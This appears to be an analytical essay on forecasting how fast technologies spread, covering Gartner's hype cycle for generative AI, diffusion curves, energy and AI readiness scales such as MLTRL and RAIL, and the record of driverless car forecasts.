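According to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024), generative AI first appeared on Gartner's Emerging Technologies chart in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2023, Gartner placed it at the peak and expected it to deliver major benefits within two to five years. A year later it was past the peak, and in 2025 Gartner put it in the trough.

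The date is still unresolved, because the five-year period that began in August 2023 ends in August 2028. If the technology reaches the plateau five to eight years after its first appearance in 2020, that would be the "normal" speed in the 2003 account, but slower than the three to five years that Gartner now calls common.

Whether generative AI has already reached the plateau depends on which population is counted. More than a billion people now use AI, or about one in eight worldwide, whereas 30 per cent of the world's population would be about 2.5 billion. The share is surely much higher among office workers or students in rich countries, and an analyst who had named one of those groups in 2023 could probably call the forecast correct today.

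Companies were slower at first. The Economist cited US Census Bureau data from 2024 showing that 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier that year. The survey question covered all AI, so the share using generative AI may have been lower. Even so, about 5% is more than Linden and Fenn expected for a technology just leaving the peak, since they wrote that adoption is often well below 5% even at the start of the later slope.

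Generative AI doesn't fit their fast-track type either. Those technologies spread with little publicity and skip the peak and trough, whereas generative AI had enormous publicity and enormous numbers of users at the same time. On the curve, publicity comes years before use, but the two can coincide when an app can reach hundreds of millions of people through a web browser.

The trough label was more defensible as a description of business results. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) reported that investment in AI had reached a new high, with a focus on generative AI, but that generative AI had in most cases not yet delivered the expected business value. A company's staff can use a chatbot every day even if the company is disappointed with its return on it.

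However, "trough" would have misled people as a forecast of use. In the 2003 account, the press abandons a technology in the trough and many of its suppliers fail. Anyone who expected that to happen to generative AI after August 2024, or who read the dip from 5.4% to 5.1% as the start of a long decline, badly misjudged the next two years. The Economist doubted that AI was certain to recover from a slump in enthusiasm, but said that AI could still revolutionise the world.

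Linden and Fenn called artificial intelligence a "phoenix", a technology that keeps cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment, and The Economist counts slumps in the 1970s and 1990s. A forecaster in 2022 who compared generative AI with older kinds of AI would have expected another long disappointment, while one who compared it with free consumer software that works in a browser would have expected rapid growth. This choice of comparison mattered more to the forecast than generative AI's position on the curve, and the chart doesn't help forecasters make it.

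### Advice on when to invest

Gartner could reasonably reply that counting hits and misses misjudges the chart's purpose. Linden and Fenn's main lesson is that companies shouldn't buy a technology because it is fashionable or ignore it because it has gone out of fashion. They advise even aggressive companies to adopt a technology before the trough only when it has strategic importance. They say planners should start looking at it once it is in the trough, because solid products and honest reports of experience are beginning to appear.

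They also allow for several kinds of failure besides ghosts and phoenixes. Some technologies become obsolete when a competitor overtakes them, and others split into narrower ideas or disappear into other products. They recommend separate tools, such as scorecards, for ranking investments.

But Gartner has also made stronger claims. In the same 2003 paper, it expects most technologies to "inevitably" go through the pattern of enthusiasm and disillusionment, which is hard to reconcile with the exceptions it lists. Gartner tells clients that its method gives a view of how a technology will evolve over time. A label of "two to five years" is a forecast, even if the chart has other purposes, and a company might reasonably delay a purchase or train staff because of it.

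The advice to look again in the trough also depends on how many technologies recover. Gartner now says that "some fall off along the way", and The Economist estimates that six in ten do. On that estimate, a company that cannot tell which technologies in the trough will recover has about a 40% chance of picking a survivor. If it loses everything on the failures, the survivors must return at least $2.50 per dollar invested for it to break even (1 / 0.4).

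Adopting the technology may be a good bet for a company that can start with a small trial, which costs little to abandon and can show early whether the product works. It's a much worse bet for a company that would have to rebuild a factory before finding out. Gartner's chart shows the technology at the same position for both companies.

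## From proven technology to wide use

A technology at TRL 9 has worked in real operation for at least one user. The rating doesn't measure how many other people want the technology, what it would cost them, or what they would have to build or learn before using it. Some proven technologies reach most of their market within a few years, and others never do.

Concorde reached TRL 9 but never came into wide use. Only 14 of the supersonic airliners entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, and they carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel to carry about 100 people, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which ruled out many routes. The Boeing 747 was also at TRL 9 in 1976, and Boeing built more than 1,500 of them in total.

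### The diffusion curve

When a technology does spread, the share of potential users who have it tends to follow an S-shape, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves of this kind in 1957 to the share of Midwestern corn land that farmers had planted with hybrid seed. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the standard formula, the logistic curve. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

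share in year t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

*K* is the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt. The growth rate *b* sets how fast adoption happens, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later in time. Growth is fastest when the share reaches half of *K*.

Economists have more than one explanation for the S-curve of adoption. In "epidemic" models, people adopt after learning about the technology from existing users, so adoption is slow while there are few users. In "probit" models, the potential users with the most to gain or the best skills adopt first. Both can produce an S-curve, so a good fit doesn't show which explanation applies.

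Small differences in the growth rate move the date of wide adoption a long way. Suppose 1% of households have a product in year 0 and all of them will eventually buy it. The time until 30% have it is:

[ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.01/0.99)] / b = 3.75 / b

| Growth rate (b) | Early growth in users per year | Years from 1% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 18.7 |
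| 0.1 | 11% | 37.5 |

A forecaster who estimates *b* at 0.3 when it is really 0.2 will be six years early.

The ceiling is even harder to estimate from early data. With a growth rate of 0.3 and a ceiling of 100%, the share after five years is 4.3%. If only a quarter of households will ever want the product, it is 3.9%. A survey could easily miss that difference, yet the first product's share passes 30% in year 13, while the second's stays below 25%.

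The formula also counts every adopter equally, so a farm with one tractor counts the same as a farm with ten. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. The curve is therefore better suited to forecasting how many households will own a car than how many cars will be on the road.

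### How long spreading has taken

The broadest evidence comes from economists who compare countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated "adoption lags", the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. They revised the average to 45 years in the published version (2010).

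The study estimates when a technology arrived in each country from the shape of its growth there, rather than looking up the date of first use. In its model, use of a technology grows quickly at first because each new version adds a lot, then more slowly as later versions add less. The bend in the growth path indicates when the technology arrived. This method gave precise and plausible dates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 technology-country pairs with enough data.

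Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in the lags, and differences between countries explained 18%. A forecaster would therefore learn more from the history of similar technologies than from a country's general record of adopting technologies early or late.

Fink and colleagues, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. By technology, the average ranged from two years for 4G mobile networks to 119 for steam and motor ships, with personal computers at 14 and solar power at 56. The lag was about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented.

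Some of that acceleration is an artifact of the data. 4G was introduced in 2009 and its records end in 2023, so the measured lag can't exceed 14 years, and countries 4G hasn't reached yet are left out of the average. The researchers also counted everyone living within range of a 4G network, whether or not they had a phone that could use it. The two-year figure is therefore a good estimate of how quickly operators introduced 4G coverage, but it is a poor guide to when people began using it.

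A technology that has arrived in a country is still a long way from wide use. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, timed 13 energy and consumer technologies from the first laboratory prototype to "widespread commercialisation", which they defined as the year when the number in use, or the installed capacity for power stations, first reached 20% of its peak. They mostly used a single early market for each technology, such as Denmark for wind power. The median time was 32 years, with a range from 20 for the LCD television to 69 for the car in the United States.

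The time after market introduction is the more useful part of that period for anyone starting from TRL 9. Its median was 18 years, with a range from eight years for the video recorder in Britain to 46 for the car. Over the whole period, the four electricity generation technologies took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the other nine technologies. Gross and colleagues suggest that electricity generation took longer partly because power stations last for decades, so their owners seldom replace them.

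If "widespread commercialisation" is dated to when a technology reaches 20% of its peak, the date can change later as the peak rises. American households had 258 million vehicles in 2014, and the number was still rising. A fifth of that is about 52 million, which they passed in 1954, when well over half of families already had a car. If the fleet keeps growing, the car's date will move later still.

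Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, studied a much earlier period, the formative phase, when companies experiment with designs and build up a first market. They timed it from the first commercial product that led to a continuing series until 2.5% of potential adopters had the technology. The phase lasted an average of 22 years across 16 energy technologies, ranging from four years for an oil-refining process to 85 for the stationary steam engine. With the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end for each technology, the average rose to 75 years.

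The averages in these studies range from 22 to 47 years. Much of the difference comes from the choice of start and end points, as shown by the several technologies that appear in more than one study.

| Technology | Bento and Wilson: first continuing sales to 2.5% of adopters | Gross and colleagues: invention to 20% of peak use | Fink and colleagues: invention to arrival in the average country |
|---|---|---|---|
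| Cars | 23 years | 69 years | 39 years |
| Wind power | 15 years | 40 years | 23 years |
| Mobile phones | 14 years | 29 years | 14 years |
| Nuclear power | 13 years | 39 years | – |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs | 20 years | 33 years | – |

Studies define "invention" differently. Gross and colleagues date the invention of wind power to 1957, while Fink and colleagues date it to 1978, when a large turbine opened at Tvind in Denmark. Bento and Wilson trace its first applications to the 1890s.

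Benjamin Sovacool had argued that national energy transitions can be quick, citing cases such as nuclear power in France. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) made the same complaint in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replying that he was comparing transitions that researchers had defined and measured differently.

A forecaster must assume a growth rate to convert one end point into another. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, going from 2.5% to 20% takes about eight years if the growth rate *b* is 0.3 and about 23 years if it is 0.1. Adding a fixed number of years to Bento and Wilson's results would therefore be wrong for most technologies.

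The studies seem to disagree about whether diffusion is speeding up. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies arrived faster throughout the two centuries they covered, while Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases. Both could be right, since a country can copy a working technology sooner than it once could, even if working out the problems in the first market still takes as long.

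Gross and colleagues also picked only technologies that had succeeded, as did Bento and Wilson. LED lights are a partial exception, since Gross and colleagues list them at 24 years although the lights hadn't reached the threshold when the data ended. Neither sample includes anything like Concorde, so the median of 32 years can't be used as the time by which a newly proven technology has an even chance of being widespread.

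### What holds a proven technology back

High cost is the most obvious obstacle, and German solar power shows how much it can matter. Bell Laboratories built a practical solar cell in 1954. According to the IEA RETD TCP's *Commercial Readiness Index Assessment* (2017), a study for an international renewable energy programme, Germany's early support schemes in the 1990s paid too little or were too small, and hardly anyone installed panels. Cheap loans for 100,000 roofs began to change this in 1998. In 2004 the government tied its payments for solar electricity to the panels' actual cost, with no limit on system size or total capacity. Installations then grew at an unprecedented rate until 2012.

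A TRL would not have helped forecast that growth, because the big change in 2004 was in the return to roof owners. But a high starting price is not a reliable warning either. Bento and Wilson found that initial cost didn't explain how long formative phases lasted. A high price matters less if early buyers are willing to pay it. Nuclear power was expensive, but military demand during the Second World War helped it get through its formative phase in 13 years.

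Missing infrastructure seems to cause longer delays. Bento and Wilson sorted their technologies by how readily each could replace something people already used, and the ready substitutes generally had shorter formative phases. Jet aircraft, which could use existing airports, took seven years, while cars, which needed better roads and places to refuel, took 23. Coal power was an exception, taking only nine years although it was not classed as a ready substitute. The researchers assigned the groups by judgement, so knowing which technologies had been slow could have influenced them.

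Regulation can completely prevent a technology's deployment until the rules change. Manufacturers sold the first large combined-cycle gas turbines, which use the waste heat from a gas turbine to generate more electricity, in Japan and France in 1970. From 1975 to 1990, European rules restricted the use of gas for generating power. Gross and colleagues found that once the restriction ended, Britain went from its first commercial plant to 20% of peak capacity in five years. In 1989, there were no British deployment data from which to project this growth. Britain also opened its electricity market to competition at about this time, so the growth can't all be attributed to the change in the gas rules.

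The effect of skills is harder to isolate, because people usually train for a trade once there is work in it. Object-oriented programming is probably the clearest case, since it needed no new roads or permits. Linden and Fenn attribute its slow adoption partly to the new skills it required. Germany's 1998 solar loans increased demand and the number of skilled installers at the same time. A count of trained installers in 1997 would have made solar look further from wide use than it was.

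The products people already own can also slow the spread of a better one. LED lights went on sale in Britain in 2002, but Gross and colleagues report that they were only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. Most homes already had bulbs that worked. Established energy technologies have further advantages because decades of production have made them cheaper and governments have written rules to suit them.

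Yet an established product can also make it easier for its replacement to spread. The LCD television took 20 years from invention to wide use, less than half as long as the cathode ray tube television, whose makers had to wait for people to want a television at all. Across the sample, the median was 27 years for replacement products and 35.5 years for entirely new kinds of product. The sample has only nine products, so that gap could be due to chance, and two of the four new kinds took less than 30 years.

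### Scales for commercial readiness

Several energy agencies have built scales to cover what TRLs leave out. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency published its Commercial Readiness Index (CRI) in 2014, because TRLs were not much use to it once a technology had reached the demonstration stage. The index has six levels, which the European Science-Media Hub's *Technological and commercial readiness* describes:

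| CRI level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hypothetical commercial proposition |
| 2 | Commercial trial |
| 3 | Commercial scale-up |
| 4 | Multiple commercial applications |
| 5 | Market competition driving widespread deployment |
| 6 | "Bankable" asset class |

Assessors also rate eight indicators from 1 to 6, including costs, regulation, stakeholder acceptance, and supply chain and skills. A technology can score well on performance and still score only 2 on skills. However, the index's top levels largely describe diffusion that has already happened. A technology at level 5 is by definition being widely deployed, so only the lower levels could predict wide use.

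Carbon Trust, a consultancy working for IEA RETD TCP, applied the index to solar power in Germany and offshore wind in Britain. It scored German solar at about 2.5 in 1998 and close to 6 by 2017. The exercise helped describe which policies had affected which obstacles, but the consultants already knew that both technologies had succeeded. They also warned that different people could score the same technology differently, and that the index left out infrastructure and political support. Leaving out infrastructure is a serious omission, given Bento and Wilson's results.

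The US Department of Energy's Adoption Readiness Levels (ARLs) do include it. Tian, Mees and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial Adoption Readiness Assessment Tool (CARAT)*, list 17 kinds of risk in four groups: whether the product offers good value, whether the market will accept it, whether the necessary money, materials and workers are available, and whether regulators and communities will allow it. Assessors rate each risk low, medium or high. They can then count the medium and high ratings and look up a score from 1 to 9. Part of the table looks like this:

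| Medium risks | No high risks | 1 high risk | 2 high risks | 3 high risks | 4 high risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Concorde would surely have rated as high risk for cost, regulation, environmental harm and community opposition. Its ARL would therefore have been at most 3, in the "low readiness" band, while its TRL was 9. This supports the tool, though it is easy to score a famous failure correctly in hindsight.

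The table also gives some strange results. A technology that is illegal but has no other risks scores 8, which counts as "high readiness". One with eight moderate risks and no high ones scores 1. Tian and colleagues recognise that a few unsolved high risks can stop a technology, and they let users change the table to suit their needs. That makes sense for an office managing its own projects, but two organisations could agree on all 17 ratings and still publish different scores. Tian and colleagues make the score optional and warn of its "false precision". The Department of Energy's *Who Should Use ARL?* likewise states that the tool isn't meant to be a rigorous quantitative analysis.

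Some of the ratings contain checkable forecasts. A technology rates as low risk on cost only if it is already cheaper than its rivals or is on course to match them within three years. But Tian and colleagues advise assessors to assume that policy won't change, and it often does. Their example was a US tax credit for clean hydrogen, then open to projects that began construction before 2033. In 2025 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2027. An assessor who had correctly followed the advice in 2023 would still have been too optimistic about hydrogen.

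The International Energy Agency took a simpler approach and added two levels to the TRL scale. The IEA's *Innovation Gaps* defines a level 9 technology as commercially available but needing further improvement to stay competitive. A level 10 technology is commercial but needs more work to integrate it at scale, and a level 11 technology has predictable growth. The added levels at least stop people from treating level 9 as the end of the process. But they have no adoption threshold, so a technology could be at level 11 with a small, steady share of its market.

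None of the agencies' accounts of these three scales includes a test of earlier scores against later adoption. The Australian index comes closest, with two cases scored in hindsight. ARLs have had little time to build a record. The Niskanen Center's *Adoption Readiness Levels for Energy Technologies* (2026) describes a national laboratory's assessment of flow batteries. The center has also published its own assessment of new kinds of geothermal power, with others to follow. The center hopes that tracking scores over time will show when a technology no longer needs public support, but this requires repeated scores for the same technology, which don't exist yet.

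The IEA has updated its ratings for years, so its scores can be compared over time. It found that only 20% of designs already at TRL 9 had progressed further since 2020, compared with about 40% of those that had not yet reached the market. These are the agency's own ratings rather than sales figures, and a technology can sell much better without moving up a level. Still, one in five is a more realistic starting estimate of a TRL 9 energy technology's chance of moving up within about five years than a planner might infer from its top score on NASA's scale.

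## Readiness scales written for AI

The energy agencies extended the TRL scale beyond first use. AI researchers have had the more basic problem of working out what a score refers to. A solar panel does the same job on every roof, but one AI model might translate a contract, write a program and plan a holiday, and do some of these much better than others.

In *AI Watch*, a 2020 report for the European Commission, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo argue that machine translation has no TRL until someone specifies how much it has to do. They put software that conveys the gist of a text at TRL 9, and software that could produce a high-quality translation of anything, including novels, at TRL 1.

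An AI system's performance can also depend heavily on where people use it. According to the same report, facial analysis could be over 99% accurate on full frontal images in controlled conditions, but recognition from partial or poor images was sometimes only 30% to 50% accurate.

Tests of an AI system may also stop applying when the system changes. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) explains that NASA qualifies a design for flight once, however many copies it builds, as long as the design doesn't change. But an AI developer may change a model every few months, and some systems keep learning after deployment.

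### A rating for each degree of generality

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues deal with the first problem by giving each technology several TRLs. They chose 12 technologies and divided each into three to six levels of generality, with each level meant to include everything in the one below. For home cleaning robots, the levels and ratings were:

| Generality | What the robot does | TRL in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
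| 1 | One task without handling varied objects, such as vacuuming | 9 |
| 2 | One task that involves handling varied objects, such as folding laundry | 3 |
| 3 | Many different chores | 1 |

For each level, the authors searched the research literature and the market for the highest TRL that any company or laboratory had reached. They used the best performer rather than an average because competitors copy digital technologies quickly. A panel of 16 specialists then commented on the ratings, and the authors showed remaining doubts as error bars.

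This improves on a single score, because a successful robot vacuum cleaner no longer makes home robots in general look finished. The authors also warn that research funders who demand a high TRL encourage applicants to solve a very narrow version of a problem, and that the solution may not be useful elsewhere.

The ratings are still expert opinion. The report calls the panel independent, but 14 of its 16 members worked for the European Commission or the Polytechnic University of Valencia, as did all three authors. Some ratings are also unclear. For unrestricted handwriting, the main text gives TRL 5 to 9, while the chart caption gives TRL 2 to 6.

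The authors also proposed using the charts for forecasting. They consider a technology more promising if its TRL falls gradually as generality increases than if it drops suddenly. A sudden drop suggests that researchers still need a fundamental discovery, while a gradual one suggests that the main ideas already exist. But the authors acknowledge that splitting one level of generality into several can make a steep curve flatter, so the curve's shape depends partly on how the assessors define the levels.

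### Letting a project move back down

Alexander Lavin and colleagues designed the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), published in 2022, as a process for teams to follow while they build a system. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, match its ten levels to the evidence a project should have at each stage, roughly as follows:

| MLTRL | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Principles, but no experiments |
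| 1 | Exploratory experiments on sample or artificial data |
| 2 | Tests on benchmarks, with defined measures of success |
| 3 | Components that work together in a controlled setting |
| 4 | Tests on real data from the intended use |
| 5 | A model that works as part of a larger process, ready for a product team |
| 6–7 | A prototype in its real setting |
| 8 | A complete system that has passed all its checks |
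| 9 | Sustained operation, with monitoring and maintenance |

A project must pass a review by people from several disciplines before it moves up a level, and the team records its status on a standard "TRL Card". The team can also send the project back to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". For example, a hospital testing a model at level 7 might buy new scanners whose images look different from the ones the model was trained on. The team could then return the model to level 4, test it on the new images and work back up.

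Level 9 requires the team to launch the system, watch for changes in the incoming data and for falling performance, and have a process for retraining the model. This handles updates better than an ordinary TRL does, because the score can fall when the evidence behind it no longer applies.

Switchbacks make the levels harder to use for forecasting, though. The NASA transition times assume that a technology reaches each level once. A machine learning project might reach level 5 three times, and someone who counted only the time since the last would badly underestimate how long the work took. A public list of current levels wouldn't show these repeats, so a forecaster would need each project's full history.

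### Trust as a second score

Hobbs and colleagues developed their scale for spacecraft that make some decisions without a human controller. The US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had set up a joint group on the subject in 2019. Its members thought ordinary TRLs were based on the assumption that a human operator would supply values and judgement. They therefore proposed two scores, each from 1 to 9, to be used alongside TRLs.

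The first score covers the technology. At each level, assessors look at how well tests have shown that the system works, how realistic its setting is, how finished the software is, and how well it works with its operators. The second score covers trust, and it rises as more people find the system's performance acceptable and understandable. At levels 1 and 2 only the designer must be satisfied, and at levels 3 and 4 a tester must be. Operators first judge the system at level 5, in a simulation, and at level 7 they judge it in its real environment. Level 9 requires the whole community of operators to accept it, including in conditions known to cause errors.

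The paper illustrates the first score with an imaginary satellite that learns to dock with another by trial and error. At level 2, the satellite is a single moving point in a simplified simulation. At level 5, engineers test the software on ground equipment that imitates a spacecraft. At level 7, a real satellite in orbit practises docking with a simulated one, so a mistake can't cause a collision.

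Having both scores helps a manager spot a mismatch between trust and maturity. High trust in an immature system is a sign of overconfidence, while low trust in a mature one means operators may leave a useful tool switched off. One pilot in an earlier study of cockpit automation thought a single mistake would probably be enough to make pilots leave it off. A trust score could therefore be a better guide than a TRL to whether people will use a system.

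The scale needs more work before anyone relies on it for that. The docking example is hypothetical, and "universally accepted" is a very demanding standard if one unhappy operator can keep a system at level 8. The software requirement for level 7 also seems to have been copied by mistake from level 3. It requires only "early prototypes", although level 6 already requires code that meets all flight standards.

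### RAIL's automatic ratings

Vasquez and colleagues, at Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute, published RAIL in August 2026. It uses a group of AI agents to read a project description and assign the project a level from 1 to 9, on a scale that combines AI Watch, MLTRL and an older set of ratings for data and algorithms.

One agent first assigns a level based on the most realistic setting in which the project has worked. Six others each look for one kind of problem, such as unclear goals, poor data or doubts about whether the team may legally use the data. An agent that finds a problem can cap the score at 6 or 4, but it must quote the passage that shows it. If the description doesn't mention the subject, there is no cap. Ordinary software then takes the lowest number:

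recommended level = min(evidence level, six caps, certification cap)

The certification cap limits a project in a regulated field to 7 if it has no stated approval. Finally, a "chief expert" agent reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it.

The test data were ten master's and doctoral theses from one institution, mostly on robotics and computer vision. Vasquez and colleagues report no accuracy figure, because no human experts had rated the theses and there were no correct answers to compare with. They instead compared RAIL with a single AI model that applied each of three scales:

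| Method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, original TRLs | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| Single model, AI Watch's TRLs | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Single model, RAIL's scale | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| RAIL | 4.5 | 3–5 |

The single model put six of the ten theses at TRL 7 on AI Watch's version of the scale, one of them because an algorithm had reconstructed one physical object with a real camera. Vasquez and colleagues reasonably call this inflated, since student projects are rarely close to deployment. On the same scale, RAIL lowered a thesis on detecting tomatoes from 5 to 4 because its test data were unbalanced, a problem that was reported in the thesis but that the single model missed.

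But lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate, and RAIL's rules mostly push scores down. A program that gave every thesis a 4 would have been within one level of RAIL's score on all ten. The test also didn't include any widely used products, so it can't show whether RAIL would recognise one.

An earlier AI assistant had a slightly better test. Vasquez and colleagues report that Betancourt and colleagues compared its ratings of eight prototypes with those of experts. It matched the experts on four and was one level off on three, but experts often disagree about ordinary TRLs. Neither test checked whether projects with higher scores were more likely to reach users.

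### AI Watch's 2020 ratings six years later

Most of these scales are meant to guide decisions about work in progress. An MLTRL review helps a team decide whether to move on, and it can do this well without predicting a date. RAIL is meant to help investors, managers and governments compare projects. AI Watch was written for people who propose or assess research projects, but it also describes its charts as useful for short-term and mid-term forecasting. A related article is titled *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels*.

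AI Watch's ratings are now old enough to compare with what happened. The table compares five of them with rough judgements of how people use each technology in late 2026.

| Technology | TRL in 2020 | Stated expectation | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a task in any field from a few examples | 2 | No breakthrough to TRL 9 in the near term | In everyday use for text and code, less reliable from video |
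| High-quality automatic translation in restricted fields | 1–3 | None for restricted fields, but "a utopia" for unrestricted text | In routine use between major languages |
| Transcribing free conversation in restricted settings | 3–7 | Bigger datasets and models would deal with noise and accents | A standard feature of meeting software |
| Open-ended virtual assistants | 1–3 | Possibly rapid progress, because of heavy investment | In use by hundreds of millions of people |
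| Home robots that handle varied objects | 3 | More innovation needed before general cleaning robots | Rare in homes |

The first four moved faster than their ratings suggested. If an assistant at TRL 1 in 2020 had taken 14 years, the median for the NASA technologies, it would have been ready in about 2034. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two years after AI Watch came out. ChatGPT didn't meet every part of the definition, which included learning a user's routines and anticipating requests, but it could already discuss almost any subject.

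Home robots were slower to arrive. A reader in 2020 who relied only on the TRLs would have expected laundry-folding robots before open-ended assistants or software that could learn a task in any field. A few robot vacuum cleaners now have an arm that can pick up a sock, but most can't handle objects.

The written expectations were more accurate than the numbers in two cases. The authors correctly expected larger datasets and models to greatly improve speech recognition in difficult conditions, and correctly suspected that assistants might advance quickly. They were wrong about learning from examples, partly because they thought it might depend on symbolic representations of knowledge. Large neural networks, trained mainly on text, developed this ability without such representations.

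That rating was probably too low even at the time. In May 2020, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model that could pick up many text tasks from a few examples. That was at least a proof of concept, or TRL 3. So some of the apparent speed comes from a starting score that was too low.

The second edition, *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), kept the ratings for learning from examples and for translation without correcting them. It also rated a new technology, software that can create images or audio of any kind, at TRL 2 to 6 and described it as still having "a long way to go". Several companies opened general image generators to the public that year.

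These examples can't be used to calculate a success rate for AI Watch, because they are not a random sample and "near term" has no date. However, they are evidence against its rule that gradual curves are more promising than steep ones. Translation, assistants, home robots and learning from examples all had a sharp drop in TRL between two levels of generality, but only home robots then progressed slowly.

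The rule probably failed because the charts treat each technology as if it advanced independently, whereas large language models improved translation, assistants and learning from examples at about the same time. Robots gained less, since better language skills don't give a machine the dexterity to fold a shirt. The 2022 edition added a section on "massive multi-modal models", which work with several kinds of data, such as text and images. But it listed them as a separate technology alongside translation, so the translation chart looked the same as in 2020.

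## Driverless vehicles and robots

Driverless cars are the most complete test of readiness forecasts for AI in the physical world. In the 2010s, carmakers, technology companies, governments and Gartner published forecast dates for them, and many of those dates have passed.

### What the SAE levels describe

People usually describe a driverless car's progress with a level from 0 to 5. The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering body. They set out how a person and a system divide the work of driving:

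| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver does one, system does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must stay ready | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
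| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could go |

Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 because it controls the car's speed while the driver steers. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels apply to features, not whole vehicles. The same car could have Level 2 assistance on the highway and a Level 4 system that parks it with nobody inside.

SAE's driving automation levels are numbered like TRLs, but the manufacturer assigns them according to what it designed a feature to do, not how close the feature is to use. A Level 4 prototype that has never left a test track therefore has the same level as a taxi service with millions of customers. SAE classes the levels as nominal, meaning that they are names for categories, while TRLs form an ordinal scale.

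*Automated driving*, SAE's early summary of the levels, warned that they "imply no particular order of market introduction". Level 4 did reach the public before Level 3. Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, opened Level 4 taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Honda leased out the first officially approved Level 3 cars, in Japan, about five months later.

Level 4 also covers a wide range of abilities, from a slow shuttle in a town centre to a taxi on a freeway. The conditions a feature is designed for, which SAE calls its "operational design domain", are much more useful to a forecaster than the level itself. Waymo's taxis have stayed at Level 4 while their service expanded to more cities and to freeways, and then stopped covering freeways.

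### Forecasts from the 2010s

The table compares some well-known forecasts with what happened. "Mainstream" refers to the start of Gartner's plateau.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Gartner | More than 10 years from mainstream | Correct: not mainstream by 2020 |
| 2015 | Gartner | 5–10 years from mainstream | Not mainstream by 2025 |
| 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service in 2021 | Ford closed its driverless car venture in 2022 |
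| 2017 | Gartner | More than 10 years from mainstream | Correct so far |
| 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its Cruise service opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
| 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 new cars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | A little over 70,000 rides a day in late 2026 |
| 2019 | Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First public rides in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
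| 2019 | Singapore | Driverless buses in three areas from 2022 | A small shuttle service in one of them from April 2026 |

The companies and the Singapore government all forecast dates that were too early, usually by at least three years. Companies had a reason to name early dates because they were competing for investors and engineers. The table also overrepresents bold forecasts because people remember them.

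Some forecasters corrected their predictions before the predicted date. KPMG's *2020 Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index* (2020) quotes Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, who said in April 2019 that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Ford still planned to launch its first one in 2021, only within a mapped area and for narrow uses, but that plan failed too.

Gartner did best, mainly because it was pessimistic in 2010 and again in 2017. Its 2015 estimate implied mainstream adoption by 2025, while its 2017 estimate ruled that out before 2027. But a city's transport department relying on the 2017 estimate might have concluded that it had nothing to plan for until 2027, even though driverless taxis reached some cities' streets years earlier.

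### Half a million rides a week, but no freeways

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In November 2026 it operated in 13 areas in the United States and used freeways in five of them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

That month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard". The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that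 year. Similar incidents had led to the first pause in May, and Waymo had begun restoring the rides in late July.

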